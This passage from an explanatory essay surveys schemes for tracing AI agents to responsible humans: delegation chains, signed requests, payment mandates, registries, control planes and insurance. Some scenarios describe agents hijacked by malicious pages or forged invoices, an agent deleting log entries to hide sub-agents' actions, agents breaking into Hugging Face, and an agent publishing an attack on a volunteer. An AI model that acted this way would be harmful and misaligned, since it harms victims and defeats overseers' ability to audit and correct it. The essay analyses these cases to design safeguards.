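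The service also receives information about what the agent cannot do. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives the agent every record, as it would a doctor, including a specialist's video. The agent can only read text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have requested that a human review the video.

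Somebody still has to turn Maria's wishes into terms that a computer can check. She might tell her agent to "sort out the trains, nothing too expensive", and two language models could interpret that differently. South and colleagues propose that a model translate the request into fixed rules, which the user corrects or approves. These rules would mostly limit the resources an agent can use, such as which accounts it can reach, because ordinary software can enforce such limits even when someone has tricked the agent. When one agent passes a task to another, the second would send back its own structured interpretation of the limits for the first agent or the user to approve.

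The weak point is the start of the chain. South and colleagues would let a delegation token link to an email account or a company login, as well as to a robust digital identity. Anyone who took over Maria's email could then sign delegations as Maria, and every later check would pass.

### Two proposals from 2026

Two newer proposals are designed to record more about the human at the start of the chain. They share much of their vocabulary but now differ on what a service should do when a check fails.

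The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) records what a person asked for and how each agent understood it. Asiri Dalugoda of the company Helixar wrote it because a task can change as agents pass it along. He compares such a change to an intern who is sent out for a coffee and returns with a pound of beans. Each agent may have stayed within its authority, so no system refused anything and no log records where the request changed.

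An HDP token has a header with an ID, dates and a session, followed by sections on the principal and the scope. The scope includes the request, ideally in the principal's own words, and the tools and data that the principal allowed. Each agent that handles the task then adds an entry with its name, the time and a summary of how it understood the task. The issuer, the person or system that created the token, signs every entry. Each signature also covers all the earlier ones, so altering or removing an entry in the middle breaks the signatures that follow.

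Services were originally meant to check an HDP token before acting. In the first version, which Dalugoda (2026) described in *HDP* in March, a recipient ran seven checks and rejected the token if any failed. Tokens expired after 24 hours by default and worked in only one session. By October, Dalugoda had removed all of this. Now a service must not grant or refuse anything because of an HDP token, and a failed verification becomes a finding for an auditor.

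The change followed criticism from a reviewer, Alan Karp. A check that can deny a request is an access control system, whatever its designer calls it. Running a second access control system alongside the first gives attackers another way in, and the first may wrongly treat the second's refusals as malfunctions.

Zagarella's Verified Human Root Attestation is the first document in Maria's chain. It covers much less than HDP because it leaves out her request and the agents' summaries, but a service has to act on it.

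| | HDP, October 2026 version | Verified Human Root, August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a live person | Optional | Required, from one person or from a set number in a group |
| Main fields | Header, principal, scope, agents' entries, signature | Identity reference, details of the liveness check, one-time number, freshness window, revocation address, issuer and signature |
| One-time binding | None; the session ID helps auditors match records | The attestation is valid for one issuance only |
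| Freshness | Auditors flag entries made after the end date | The liveness check must fall within a set window around the issuance |
| Revocation | None, because the token gives no authority | Revoking the attestation cancels the whole chain |
| When a check fails | The service records it and must not refuse because of it | The service must refuse the request |

The one-time number stops anyone from attaching Monday's liveness check to a new grant on Thursday. The freshness rule compares the time of the check with the time of the grant, but not with the time of the purchase. A ticket bought on Friday afternoon would still rely on Monday's check, so the rule doesn't settle how often a person should be checked again.

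Revocation in Zagarella's draft lets Maria cancel everything that descends from the attestation if she loses her phone, whatever the state of the individual keys. But to stop one misbehaving sub-agent and keep the rest, she would need some other way to cancel the second grant alone.

A railway that cannot resolve an attestation must reject the request, so an outage at the attestation company could stop legitimate sales. HDP avoids this because an auditor needs only the issuer's public key to check a record, even years later and without a network connection. In March Dalugoda estimated that checking a ten-entry token takes less than two milliseconds.

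The duty also covers only chains that include a claim that they start with a verified human. An attacker cannot remove that claim from Maria's chain without breaking its signatures. But an attacker with a working key could start a new chain without the claim, and the draft would not require the railway to reject it. To block such chains, the railway has to make its own rule that it sells only to agents whose chains start with a verified human.

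HDP's record is easier to cut short. An agent can delete the last entries to hide what its sub-agents did, and the remaining record still passes verification. It can also hand over a task without adding an entry. Because the issuer signs everything, an entry shows only that the issuer recorded the agent's part in the task, not that the agent agreed to it. Dalugoda now says that where a service uses capability certificates, like the grants in Maria's chain, they are the better record of who had authority. He suggests putting the request and the summaries inside them. Maria's chain could then record both who she is, in the attestation, and what she wanted, in the request and summaries.

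Both proposals are individual drafts, not standards. Zagarella offered his to a proposed auditing group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. His draft expires in February 2027 unless he replaces it.

Zagarella leaves the quality of the liveness check to outside certification and concedes that an attestation is only as strong as its issuer's practices. Humanity Protocol was careless, according to a leaked admission by its founder, and an issuer that careless could sign millions of attestations that pass every check in the draft.

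### Three bad purchases with valid chains

Maria wants to go to Frankfurt am Main, the banking city. The sub-agent buys a ticket to Frankfurt an der Oder, a much smaller city on the Polish border. It buys a rail ticket for 74 euros on Wednesday, so the purchase passes all six checks. The checks test whether the sub-agent was allowed to buy the ticket, which it was under Maria's grant.

She could have named the station in the grant, and the railway would then have refused the sale. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent often receives its authority before its plan is complete, because it still has to check timetables and prices to learn which purchase makes sense.

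An HDP record might show where the mistake came in if Maria's request mentioned the banking city and a later summary mentioned the Oder. The record would be less useful if the sub-agent wrote only that it had bought a ticket to Frankfurt as requested. For this reason, Dalugoda recommends that a component outside the agent's control observe what the agent does and write the entries.

The chain would be just as valid if a malicious web page had instructed the sub-agent to buy the wrong ticket, so it can't show whether the purchase was an honest mistake or the result of an attack. It does limit the loss, because this sub-agent cannot spend more than 80 euros whatever instructions it receives. That limit may matter more to Maria than being able to trace the purchase, since she already knows whose agent made it.

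On Tuesday a thief picks up Maria's unlocked phone from a café table and tells the agent to book him a 120-euro ticket. The agent still has Monday's grant. Maria did pass the liveness check and sign, so the railway sells the ticket.

The chain protects Maria from anything larger. To get a new grant for 2,000 euros, the thief would need a new liveness check, and the one-time number keeps him from reusing the old check. But if the company that runs the check accepts the phone's passcode when the camera fails, or lets anyone with the passcode register a new face, a thief who watched her type the code can produce a new attestation in her name.

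When Maria notices the loss, she can revoke the attestation and block further purchases, but the thief may already have travelled. She then has to argue with a railway that holds signed evidence against her. If the agent had used an ordinary password, she could have said that somebody stole it, and the railway would have readily believed her. The same true account is harder to believe when the chain starts with a check of her live face. An HDP record could weaken her case further by listing the thief's instruction as her request.

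In the third variant, the agent translates Maria's "up to 200 euros on tickets" into a rule that allows 200 euros per ticket. Her phone shows her the rule, but she is boarding a bus, so she looks at the camera and taps "approve" without reading it. The agent later buys three tickets at 150 euros each, and the railway can prove that Maria was present and signed terms that allowed the purchase.

South and colleagues expect users to miss errors of this kind, especially as the rules get longer. They also warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who see too many permission requests start granting them without looking carefully. Requiring approval from two people, as Zagarella's draft allows, helps only if at least one of them reads the terms.

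Asking more often and asking less often therefore both have drawbacks. South and colleagues would let fixed rules handle routine actions and use prompts only for rare or sensitive ones. For a short rail trip, that could mean a single prompt on Monday. Maria is more likely to read one prompt than twenty, but if she misses the words "per ticket", she will not see them again before the money is spent.

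## The view that an intermediary should know who is behind the agent

Supporters of a third view think a stranger who deals with an agent would not need to know who is behind it, as long as some trusted party knows and a court can make that party name the person. Bank cards work in a similar way. A shop that takes a card rarely checks who the customer is. It relies on the bank, which checked the customer's identity before opening the account and can look up the holder if something goes wrong.

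In the June fraud, the stranger could have paid for the table without learning the woman's name. When no table arrived, the stranger would have complained to the intermediary and, with a court order if necessary, obtained the name of someone to pursue. A personhood credential alone could not have led to a name. Relying on one intermediary is also easier for the stranger than checking every grant in a delegation chain.

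However, the intermediary usually knows who is behind the agent only from its own signup check. A bank knows who opened an account last year, but not who is giving the agent instructions tonight. The bank can at least answer questions afterwards, which isn't possible when the only safeguard is a puzzle or a pseudonym.

### How an operator signs for its agents

The nearest intermediary is often the agent's operator, which may have the user's email address and payment details. A system called Web Bot Auth lets operators sign their agents' web requests, so that a site can tell where the requests come from. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works:

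1. The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
2. When the agent asks a site for a page, it signs parts of the request with the private key. It also sends the address, the time of signing and the time when the signature expires.
3. The site fetches the public key from the address and checks the signature.

The site can then count, limit or block requests by address. Sites now tend to rely on the name a program sends, which anyone can copy, or on its IP address, which may belong to a cloud company with many other customers.

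According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature doesn't show who operates an agent or whether the agent is harmless. An operator that gets a bad reputation at one address can move to another. The system doesn't try to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators that want sites to recognise them.

It also doesn't identify the user. Meunier and Major warn that sites could use a key tied to one human to track that person, so they favour keys that represent a company or a role. If Maria uses a shopping assistant with a million customers, the shop sees the assistant's address and nothing about Maria. The operator may be able to match the request to her account, but it knows her real name only if it asked for her name and checked it.

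If one of the assistant's million customers misuses it, a shop must then either put up with the abuse or block all of them. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the server. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports a partial remedy, a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. The ID is presumably computed from the customer's account with the operator. If so, it resembles the pseudonym of a personhood credential but isn't limited to one per person, so somebody with ten accounts would have ten IDs.

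Web Bot Auth can also produce weak evidence. The minimum signature covers the name of the site but not the page or the contents of the request. Anyone who copies the signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that it expire within 24 hours. An operator may sign more, including a hash of the contents, but the rules don't require it. A shop that wants to be able to prove months later what an agent ordered should insist on the fuller signature.

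The system also has no way to revoke keys. If someone steals a key, the operator can remove it from the published list, but the key keeps working at each site until that site refreshes its copy.

Web Bot Auth was still a draft on 1 September 2026, when an IETF working group published its version of Meunier and Major's text. Cloudflare, which runs a list of "verified" bots, has concluded that knowing a bot's identity isn't enough. Its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announces repeated checks on whether these bots follow each site's published rules and slow down when told to. These checks put pressure on the operator to behave, but they don't help identify the operator's customer.

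### What Visa tells a shop about an agent

Payment companies start with more information about who is behind an agent, because a card can already be traced to a bank customer. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to VentureBeat, Visa vets an agent through its Intelligent Commerce programme, and the approved agent receives its own signing key. When the agent visits a shop's website, it signs its request, and the shop checks the signature against the agent's public key.

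The method builds on the same signature standard as Web Bot Auth but has tighter rules. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), each signature works only once, on one merchant's site, for either browsing or paying. Someone who copied a signature from a browsing request could not use it to pay.

The agent can send the shop three kinds of information: a signal that it is a trusted agent that wants to look at or buy a product, details that help the shop recognise the customer, and payment information. If Maria consents, the shop may receive her loyalty number, email address, phone number or a reference to a card it has on file. It may therefore learn a good deal about her, including who she is if she has bought there before. If she shares nothing, her bank still knows whose card it is, and Visa knows which company's agent used it.

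Visa calls its vetting "Know Your Agent", a play on the "know your customer" checks that banks perform. Visa's *Security and Trust* says the process ensures that consumers know who acts on their behalf. It vets the AI partner, so the bank learns nothing new about the cardholder. Maria's teenage son could tell her approved agent to buy a games console, and every check would still lead to Maria.

Visa's system is in commercial use on a small scale. Hobart-Williams (2026), in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, reports that Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners in October 2026 and expected to double the number within months. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its financial year but didn't disclose how many came from agents, and its chief executive called the agent business "very small" next to the rest. According to research that Mastercard cited in July, agents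 made 0.4% of online purchases worldwide by number and 0.2% by value.

Many shops and payment firms are still learning to accept purchases made by AI agents. In November Visa extended its "Agentic Ready" programme to more than 85 of them in Europe, according to medianet's *Visa erweitert „Agentic Ready“-Programm auf Händler, Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026). FinWave Japan's *Visa、「Agentic Ready」第2段階を開始、AIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備を拡大* (2026) reports a similar expansion to over 50 partners in Asia-Pacific. Both groups are testing, among other things, how to recognise a trusted agent.

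### A signed record of what the customer agreed to

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records a cardholder's consent in signed documents called mandates. Without them, a bank can show whose card was used but may have no record of what the cardholder told the agent to buy.

Suppose Maria wants two concert tickets that go on sale at three in the morning. Under the *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly like this:

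1. In the evening, the agent drafts her conditions: this concert, two seats, no more than 150 euros. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in her payment app, shows them to her and obtains a signature. This screen must run on ordinary code and not on a language model.
2. The signed conditions form two "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
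3. At three o'clock, the ticket shop sends the agent a signed checkout with the seats and the price.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that checkout and no other. Each contains a hash of it.
5. The company that holds Maria's payment details compares the payment mandate with her conditions and releases a payment credential.
6. The shop makes the same comparison for the purchase mandate, and its payment processor confirms that the credential is for this checkout. Signed receipts go back to the agent.

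If Maria were awake, she could approve the final checkout herself, and the open mandates would be unnecessary.

The company that has her payment details can connect all this to her account. The shop learns that the purchase meets the conditions relevant to it, and the agent must not disclose the others. None of the shop's checks depends on her name, although a shop that delivers parcels would usually have it.

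AP2 also accepts a mandate signed by an agent provider instead of Maria, if the provider is on a list that the shop or payment company trusts. If Maria later denies agreeing to 150 euros, the evidence against her may then be a claim by the company whose agent made the purchase. That company might prefer to blame a customer's mistake rather than a fault in its software.

AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code has to check each mandate. But it also relies on the agent not to present an open mandate a second time unless it has received a rejection. A hijacked agent could ignore this rule and try to buy tickets from two shops. Neither shop would know about the other, so Maria would need the company that holds her payment details to notice the second request.

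In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together can show what Maria and each company saw. The specification leaves open how long anyone must keep these records, how to retrieve them and how to settle the dispute. It also does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Version 0.2, released at the same time, added support for purchases made while the customer is absent. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, argues that today's payment systems are designed for a human at the checkout and offer little verifiable evidence of what a user intended. In July 2026, *AP2*, a page by the website-scanning company Lumar, described the protocol's adoption as "early pilots".

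Neither Web Bot Auth nor AP2 has rules about when an operator or payment company must name a customer to a victim. The stranger in the June fraud would have to find the right company, perhaps in another country, and then persuade it to name the customer or persuade a court there to order it to.

### Number plates for agents

Some researchers have proposed registries to make that search easier. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) suggested giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that people dealing with the system could use to look up information about it. An investigator would know whom to ask after an accident, and someone facing a malfunctioning system could find out who could shut it down. Chan and colleagues thought IDs were most worthwhile for systems that could have a large effect, for example by moving money or contacting people.

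Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed design, which came out of a two-day workshop in August 2026 with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. They wanted IDs partly because of a recent attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Investigators eventually traced those agents to OpenAI. Hadfield and colleagues expect harder cases, in which an attacker covers their tracks or an AI system with no human principal runs on poorly monitored computers.

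In their design, an agent registers with a third-party registry, which links it to a principal and gives it a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID). They compare the PPID to a licence plate. A passer-by learns little from it, but the registry can trace it to the responsible party. In login systems, "pairwise" means that each service sees a different identifier for the same user, as with the pseudonyms of a personhood credential. If the registry does the same, a PPID protects privacy better than a real plate, which shows everyone the same number.

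Unlike the issuer of a personhood credential, though, the registry can trace an agent to a named person. If the woman in the June fraud ignored the marketplace's demand for repayment, the stranger could still turn to the registry. The registry could in principle also tell other marketplaces that her new agent belongs to someone with an unpaid debt, though Hadfield and colleagues don't propose this.

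The registry also holds an "agent profile", which others may consult if the agent permits it. Its contents would vary by industry, but Hadfield and colleagues want four parts to be standard:

- a "bill of materials" that lists the underlying models, the tests they have gone through and the company that provides the agent
- the identity of the principal
- what the agent may do, and who approved it
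- further details that suit the setting, such as what the agent is trying to achieve

How much anyone checks would depend on the risk. Somebody selling the agent a second-hand chair might ignore its identity. A marketplace might confirm only that a PPID exists, while a bank could ask for the principal's identity and proof of authority before the agent moves a large sum. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to how people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash. They would ask more of agents that try to open bank accounts, rent AI chips or make biological materials.

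The last element is escrow, in which a neutral third party would store sensitive records, including the link between a PPID and its principal, and disclose all or part of them through due process if the agent caused harm. In the June fraud, a court might release the woman's name and the scope of the agent's authority while leaving the rest of the profile sealed. Storing so many identities in one place also creates risks.

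The proposal is less clear about who may ask for a name. One passage lets the other party to a deal trace an agent by sending the registry a request "as necessary", while another says escrowed records are released only through legal process. The difference would matter to the stranger, because a request might take a day and cost nothing, while a lawsuit over one missing table could cost more than the table. But if requests are easy, a stalker could invent a complaint to learn who runs an agent. A compromise seems necessary, perhaps a registry that forwards complaints to the principal and gives out the name only if the principal fails to respond.

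A larger difficulty is that registration would begin as a voluntary industry practice, without new laws or a new government body. The attackers who most worry Hadfield and colleagues would not volunteer. An intruder like the one that broke into Hugging Face doesn't identify itself to its victim. Registration can hinder such an agent only earlier, when it needs something from a business that requires ID, such as a bank or a company that rents out chips. An agent that already has a computer to run on and needs no money may never need such a business.

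MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an attack on a software volunteer, shows the limit of registration. Its owner could have run it without registering it anywhere, and the volunteer would have had no identifier to report. To prevent this, the sites where such agents publish would have to recognise them as agents and turn away unregistered ones.

### When an agent loses contact

A registry entry can go out of date just as a signup check can. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) give more attention to what happens to an agent's authority after registration. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which appeared in November 2026, ties every registered agent to at least one identified legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that can own property, sue and be sued. An agent without a clear owner therefore has nobody to register under, and Blycha and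 colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents.

A contract or policy, written in both ordinary language and code, sets out what the agent may do. Software attached to the agent checks its actions against these terms. The agent also carries a signed credential, which lets another organisation verify its authority without seeing its owner's internal documents. A service called a control plane issues the credential, tracks whether the terms are still in force and sends out revocations.

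Suppose a furniture company registers a buying agent in January and withdraws the agent's authority in June. The revocation would reach every copy of the checking software that holds a credential derived from the agent's registration, including copies at other organisations. Anyone who checked in July would learn that the agent no longer had authority. If the agent had hired a sub-agent in May, the company would remain responsible for what the sub-agent did, even if the sub-agent no longer existed.

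An agent that cannot reach its control plane may keep acting on the snapshot of its terms that it carries, within limits set by those terms. If the company made the snapshot valid for one hour, an agent that lost its connection at 12:00 would have to stop at 1:00. A revocation at 12:05 would not reach it in time to prevent a purchase at 12:30. A one-minute limit would leave almost no time for such purchases, but it would also stop legitimate agents whenever the network failed.

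All of this concerns contact with the control plane, which is easier to monitor than contact with a person. The agent could stay connected even though the manager who set it up has left the company and nobody has read its reports for months. Unless somebody notices and revokes its authority, the records will still show its terms as in force.

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) make a narrower proposal with the same aim, for payments. *Provable Authority* describes a product from their company, ChainIT, that checks authority each time someone relies on it, rather than only when the agent is enrolled. A routine payment may use a recently saved status, while a riskier one requires a live lookup. Approval is a credential that works once, for one exact transaction. The repeated check catches a manager whose authority has lapsed, provided the employer has updated its records.

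AULA remains largely a design. Blycha and colleagues say it still needs a formal specification, an analysis of possible attacks and tests with real data.

### When the trail ends at a company

Hadfield and colleagues, like Blycha and colleagues, trace an agent to a legal person, which may be a company. *The Human Root of Trust*, an anonymous paper, sets a stricter requirement in its slogan that every agent must trace to a human.

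A victim who wants money is often better off pursuing a company than an employee. The company may have insurance and more assets than any employee, and the victim can contact its lawyers. The trail from Hugging Face led to OpenAI, and a victim could sue without knowing any engineer's name. Blycha and colleagues note that California brought a case against the OpenAI Foundation in November 2026, alleging that OpenAI had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

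The answer is much worse if the company has almost no assets. Suppose the woman in the June fraud had registered her agent under a company with 50 euros in the bank. The stranger could find the company's name through the registry and win in court, but would collect at most 50 euros unless a judge held the owner liable for the company's debts. The woman could then set up another company and register another agent with a clean record.

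Companies also undo the per-person limit that makes personhood credentials useful. One person can own twenty companies, and a registry that counts legal persons would treat them as twenty principals. According to Hadfield and colleagues, Argentina's Congress is considering a bill for companies that humans own but only agents run. If it passes, the trail from an agent might end at a legal person with no human making its decisions.

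One remedy is for the registry to record people as well as companies. It could require each company to name an officer responsible for the agent and to declare its owners, which would show that the twenty companies belong to one person. Blackburn and colleagues partly do this by recording a "responsible party or role" for each agent. A role such as "head of purchasing" identifies a person only if the employer's records show who held it on the day in question.

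Naming a human carries a risk, because the person named may be a junior employee who had no say in how the agent worked. A company could use that employee to shield the executives who chose the agent and ignored warnings about it. I would still want the registry to list both the company and a human. A victim needs the company's name to recover money, while a regulator needs the human's name to find out who made the decision, and a marketplace needs it to keep that person out.

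### Who checks the registry

Everyone who relies on an intermediary trusts it to have done its checks, and most of them cannot confirm that it did. Humanity Protocol had reportedly verified few of the people who held its IDs, and nothing in the IDs showed this. A false entry in an agent registry could stay hidden for longer, because under escrow nobody reads the entry until something has gone wrong. Someone who then obtained a court order to see the entry would find only a made-up name.

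The existing intermediaries mostly answer to themselves or to their customers. Visa decides which agents to approve and also earns money when agents buy things. Visa loses money and trust when there is fraud, so it has a reason to be careful, but a strict standard would mean fewer partners. Web Bot Auth avoids this conflict because it approves nobody. Any operator can publish a key, and each site decides whom to trust.

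Hadfield and colleagues call for a neutral third party to hold the escrowed records, but they don't explain who would check that it is neutral. Because their plan needs no new government body, existing regulators or industry would have to do the checking at first.

Blycha and colleagues argue that whoever runs a control plane has power over other people's legal position, because the operator can decide whether an agent has authority and keeps the evidence for later disputes. They say the operator should therefore owe a court or regulator duties of accuracy and confidentiality that its customers cannot sign away. If it serves several parties, it should also be independent and impartial. They concede that the rules for such operators are "not settled".

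They also allow a company to run the control plane for its own agents, generally without a duty of impartiality. In their view, its records are credible because the company signs them and anchors them to the separate registry. This makes records hard to alter later, but it doesn't prevent the company from recording something false. For dealings between two organisations, AULA has each side sign its own account of which rules it applied and what it decided, then compares the two, which would expose a false account unless both sides gave the same one.

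That comparison cannot show whether the person named in the registry exists or knows about the agent. An inspector could check by contacting the people named in randomly chosen entries and asking whether the agent is theirs. These checks would be tedious and need funding, but they would find invented owners before someone harmed by an agent had to look for the person responsible.

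## The view that safeguards should not depend on tracing a human

Personhood credentials, signed chains and registries all need the person behind an agent to cooperate at some point, and the people most likely to do harm have the least reason to cooperate. An attacker who never registers an agent, for example, leaves no entry for an inspector to check. One response is to limit what any account can do, whoever or whatever is using it, and to set money aside for victims in advance. A more radical response is to hold the agent itself, or a company it runs, responsible for the harm.

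### When a service cannot tell who is clicking

One reason for safeguards that don't depend on tracing a human is that a service may be unable to tell a customer from the customer's agent. Some agents run in a cloud browser and sign their requests, while others work inside the customer's own browser or phone. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, points out that a service may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals from this second group as from the customer. Bot detection may suggest that software is clicking, but it can't establish whether the customer asked for that. Loosemore therefore treats a valid login as evidence that somebody controls the account, but not as proof that a human did anything.

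Agents that do identify themselves raise a different problem. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that the web's new identity layer for agents will show a site who is requesting access but not whether to grant it. An agent's signature can be genuine even when the agent is following instructions that a fraudster hid in an email.

Intent is hard to check directly, though. According to Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model*, a guess about an agent's intent can inform a decision, but an attacker can shape that guess with the same text that misleads the agent. Cloudflare also distrusts instructions that tell an agent to stay away from sensitive systems: "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." It wants ordinary software to enforce the limits when the agent acts.

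Loosemore proposes that when an agent carries evidence of who runs it and what its principal allowed, the service should check that evidence and keep a record. Before any consequential action, the service should also apply its own controls, such as a spending cap, a new confirmation prompt, a receipt and a way to undo the action. These controls would apply even when the software arrives with no evidence.

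### One bank transfer, with and without a declared agent

Suppose Daniel owes a roofer £4,000 and asks his agent to pay. A fraudster has emailed him a copy of the invoice with a different account number, and the agent uses that number. Daniel's bank follows Loosemore's briefing, with limits made up for this example.

| Control | The agent declares itself | The agent uses Daniel's own login |
|---|---|---|
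| Who sent this? | The bank checks the operator's signature | The bank sees Daniel's usual browser and has no signature to check |
| What did Daniel allow? | A signed permission covers the roofer's bill, up to £4,500, until Friday | The bank has no permission to read |
| The bank's own cap | The bank lets £500 a day through without asking, so it stops the payment | The same |
| Fresh confirmation | Daniel's phone shows the account number and the amount | The same, if the prompt reaches Daniel and not the agent |
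| Receipt | It lists the agent, the permission and the payment | It lists only the payment |
| Undo | The bank holds the money for a day, and Daniel can cancel | The same |

The declared agent is about to pay a fraudster, but it passes the first two checks because the operator's signature is real and the payment appears to be for the roofer's bill. The bank would catch the error at this stage only if Daniel's permission included the roofer's account number. Otherwise, both versions depend on the bank's cap, and then on whether Daniel compares the account number shown on his phone with one he got directly from the roofer.

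The prompt is weaker when the agent works on Daniel's phone. If he can approve the transfer by tapping a button or copying a code from a text message, software that controls the phone may be able to do the same. The bank could ask for a scan of his face or fingerprint, or send the prompt to another device. That is in effect another check for a human, but it covers only one payment, and Daniel sees what he is approving.

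Caps limit how much an agent can take each day, and receipts help the user notice a theft sooner. A fraudster who hijacked Daniel's agent could take £500 a day without triggering a prompt. If Daniel reads his statement once a month, he could lose £15,000 in 30 days, but if he reads a receipt every evening, he would lose £500. This works only if the receipt is readable. An article in Fortune (2026) includes a plain-language example, in which the user reads that the agent searched three shops and tried to check out, but that the purchase failed because the user had not authorised buying.

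A declared agent gives Daniel more control, because his permission can be stricter than the bank's rules. It also leaves better evidence. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* lists what a payment company would need in a dispute, including the user's instruction, the information the agent relied on, any warning signs it encountered, and why the company did or didn't ask for another confirmation. The bank has almost none of this for an undeclared agent.

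Loosemore's rule for the agents' entrance is "No signature, no entry", but an undeclared agent goes in through the customers' entrance and skips two of the checks. Operators will prefer that route unless the bank offers declared agents something in return, such as a higher daily cap. Loosemore tells organisations to prepare both for agents that declare themselves and for agents they can't distinguish from people.

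### What limits leave undone

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) includes "rollbacks", which void or undo what an agent has done, among the shared systems that agents will need. Rollbacks suit payments better than most other actions, because a bank can hold a transfer for a day. But nobody can recall a medical record once a stranger has read it, and deleting the post in which MJ Rathbun attacked a software volunteer would not make its readers forget it. Safeguards for actions like these have to come before the agent acts.

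Letting customers reverse payments made by agents also makes fraud easier. Someone could buy a table, collect it and then cancel the payment by claiming that an agent bought it by mistake. If the agent was undeclared, the bank cannot tell whether the claim is true. A short holding period reduces the problem because the seller can keep the table until the payment is final, but both sides lose some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

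Loosemore doesn't know whether controls designed for payments will work for benefits, health or housing. In one of his examples, objections to property-tax valuations in a Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. People using AI filed these objections, not agents working alone, and each one could be proper. Capping the size of each action would not limit the number of objections. The municipality could allow one objection per property, but a service open to everyone would need some way of counting people, which personhood credentials are meant to provide.

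The main objection to this approach is that limits stop some harm but deter nobody. The fraudster who fails with Daniel loses an email and a few minutes. If banks block 95 of every 100 attempts, five succeed, and software can send another hundred at almost no cost. Lower caps make each success less profitable, which may drive some fraudsters away. But someone who has nothing to fear from being caught will keep trying as long as the expected takings exceed the cost of an attempt, and will share what works with others.

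### Deposits, insurance and repayment by banks

A deposit gives the person behind an account something to lose even if nobody knows who they are. Malolan (2025), in *We are thinking about Proof of Personhood wrong*, explains that a small deposit deters people who need many accounts more than people who need only one. At $10 an account, a spammer who wants a million accounts needs $10 million, while someone who spreads false news from one account loses $10 with each ban and can pay again. Malolan, writing for a company that works on proofs of identity, concludes that a ban has to attach to a person's body or documents. Like Loosemore, he assumes that any activity on an account may come from an agent, but his solution still depends on tracing a human.

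A larger deposit can also compensate victims. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* bases its proposal on the *peculium* of Roman law, a separate fund that a slave owner could give a slave to do business with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. A "digital peculium" would require an agent to have registered capital or insurance against the damage it might do. The paper does not specify the amounts.

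The size matters a great deal. Suppose the marketplace in the June fraud had required a deposit of 300 euros, and the table cost 300. The stranger would get the full price back without anyone finding the woman. If the agent had sold the same table to ten strangers, each would get 30 euros. To cover everyone, the marketplace would have to keep the value of undelivered orders below the deposit:

*total price of orders paid for but not yet delivered ≤ deposit*

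An agent with 300 euros on deposit could then sell one such table at a time. Every buyer would be safe, but an honest seller with ten tables would need to deposit 3,000 euros or wait for each table to be delivered before selling the next.

Insurance requires far less money than individual deposits. If the marketplace had 10,000 agents and 20 of them each cheated somebody out of 300 euros a year, deposits of 300 euros per agent would tie up 3 million euros. The losses would be only 6,000 euros a year, so a compulsory fund could cover them for 60 cents per agent per year, plus its running costs. The marketplace could collect this from every account without asking for a name. The fund would have to pay even when the principal planned the fraud, a case that ordinary liability insurance often excludes.

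But the woman in the June fraud would lose 60 cents instead of 300 euros. The fund could raise her premium next year or refuse to cover her, but only if it recognised her when she returned with a new account. So an insurer that wants to discourage fraud has its own reasons to find out who its customers are.

Britain has a scheme that repays fraud victims without waiting for anyone to find the culprit. When a fraudster tricks a consumer into making a bank transfer, the sending bank must in most cases repay the consumer up to £85,000, and the receiving bank then bears half the cost. The law firm Freshfields (2026) thinks the scheme might indicate how regulators could divide losses from fraud involving agents, on which they had not yet issued guidance. If the rule covered Daniel, he would get his £4,000 back and each bank would pay £2,000. The receiving bank would then have a reason to check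 more carefully who opens accounts with it.

The agent's operator would pay nothing under that split, although its software accepted a forged invoice. If a regulator wanted operators to build agents that are harder to fool, it would have to make operators pay a share. That would be easy if the agent were declared, but otherwise the bank might not know that an agent was involved, let alone who operated it.

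### Suing the ship

Some agents may have no human behind them to deter. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* imagines an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. A rule that every agent must have a responsible owner wouldn't help, because the owner is dead. In other cases, owners might hide their control behind anonymous companies or escape liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

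The paper compares this with an old problem in maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage, and its owner may be in another country or behind a series of shell companies. Courts therefore allow a claim against the ship itself, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship has a mind. The authorities arrest the ship in port, and if the owner doesn't come forward and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the victim.

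A court might seize the money an agent operates with or "arrest" its core software. The court could also cancel the agent's registration, which the paper treats as a title representing the right to do business. Companies would then refuse to deal with the agent for fear of being sanctioned themselves, making it something like a medieval outlaw.

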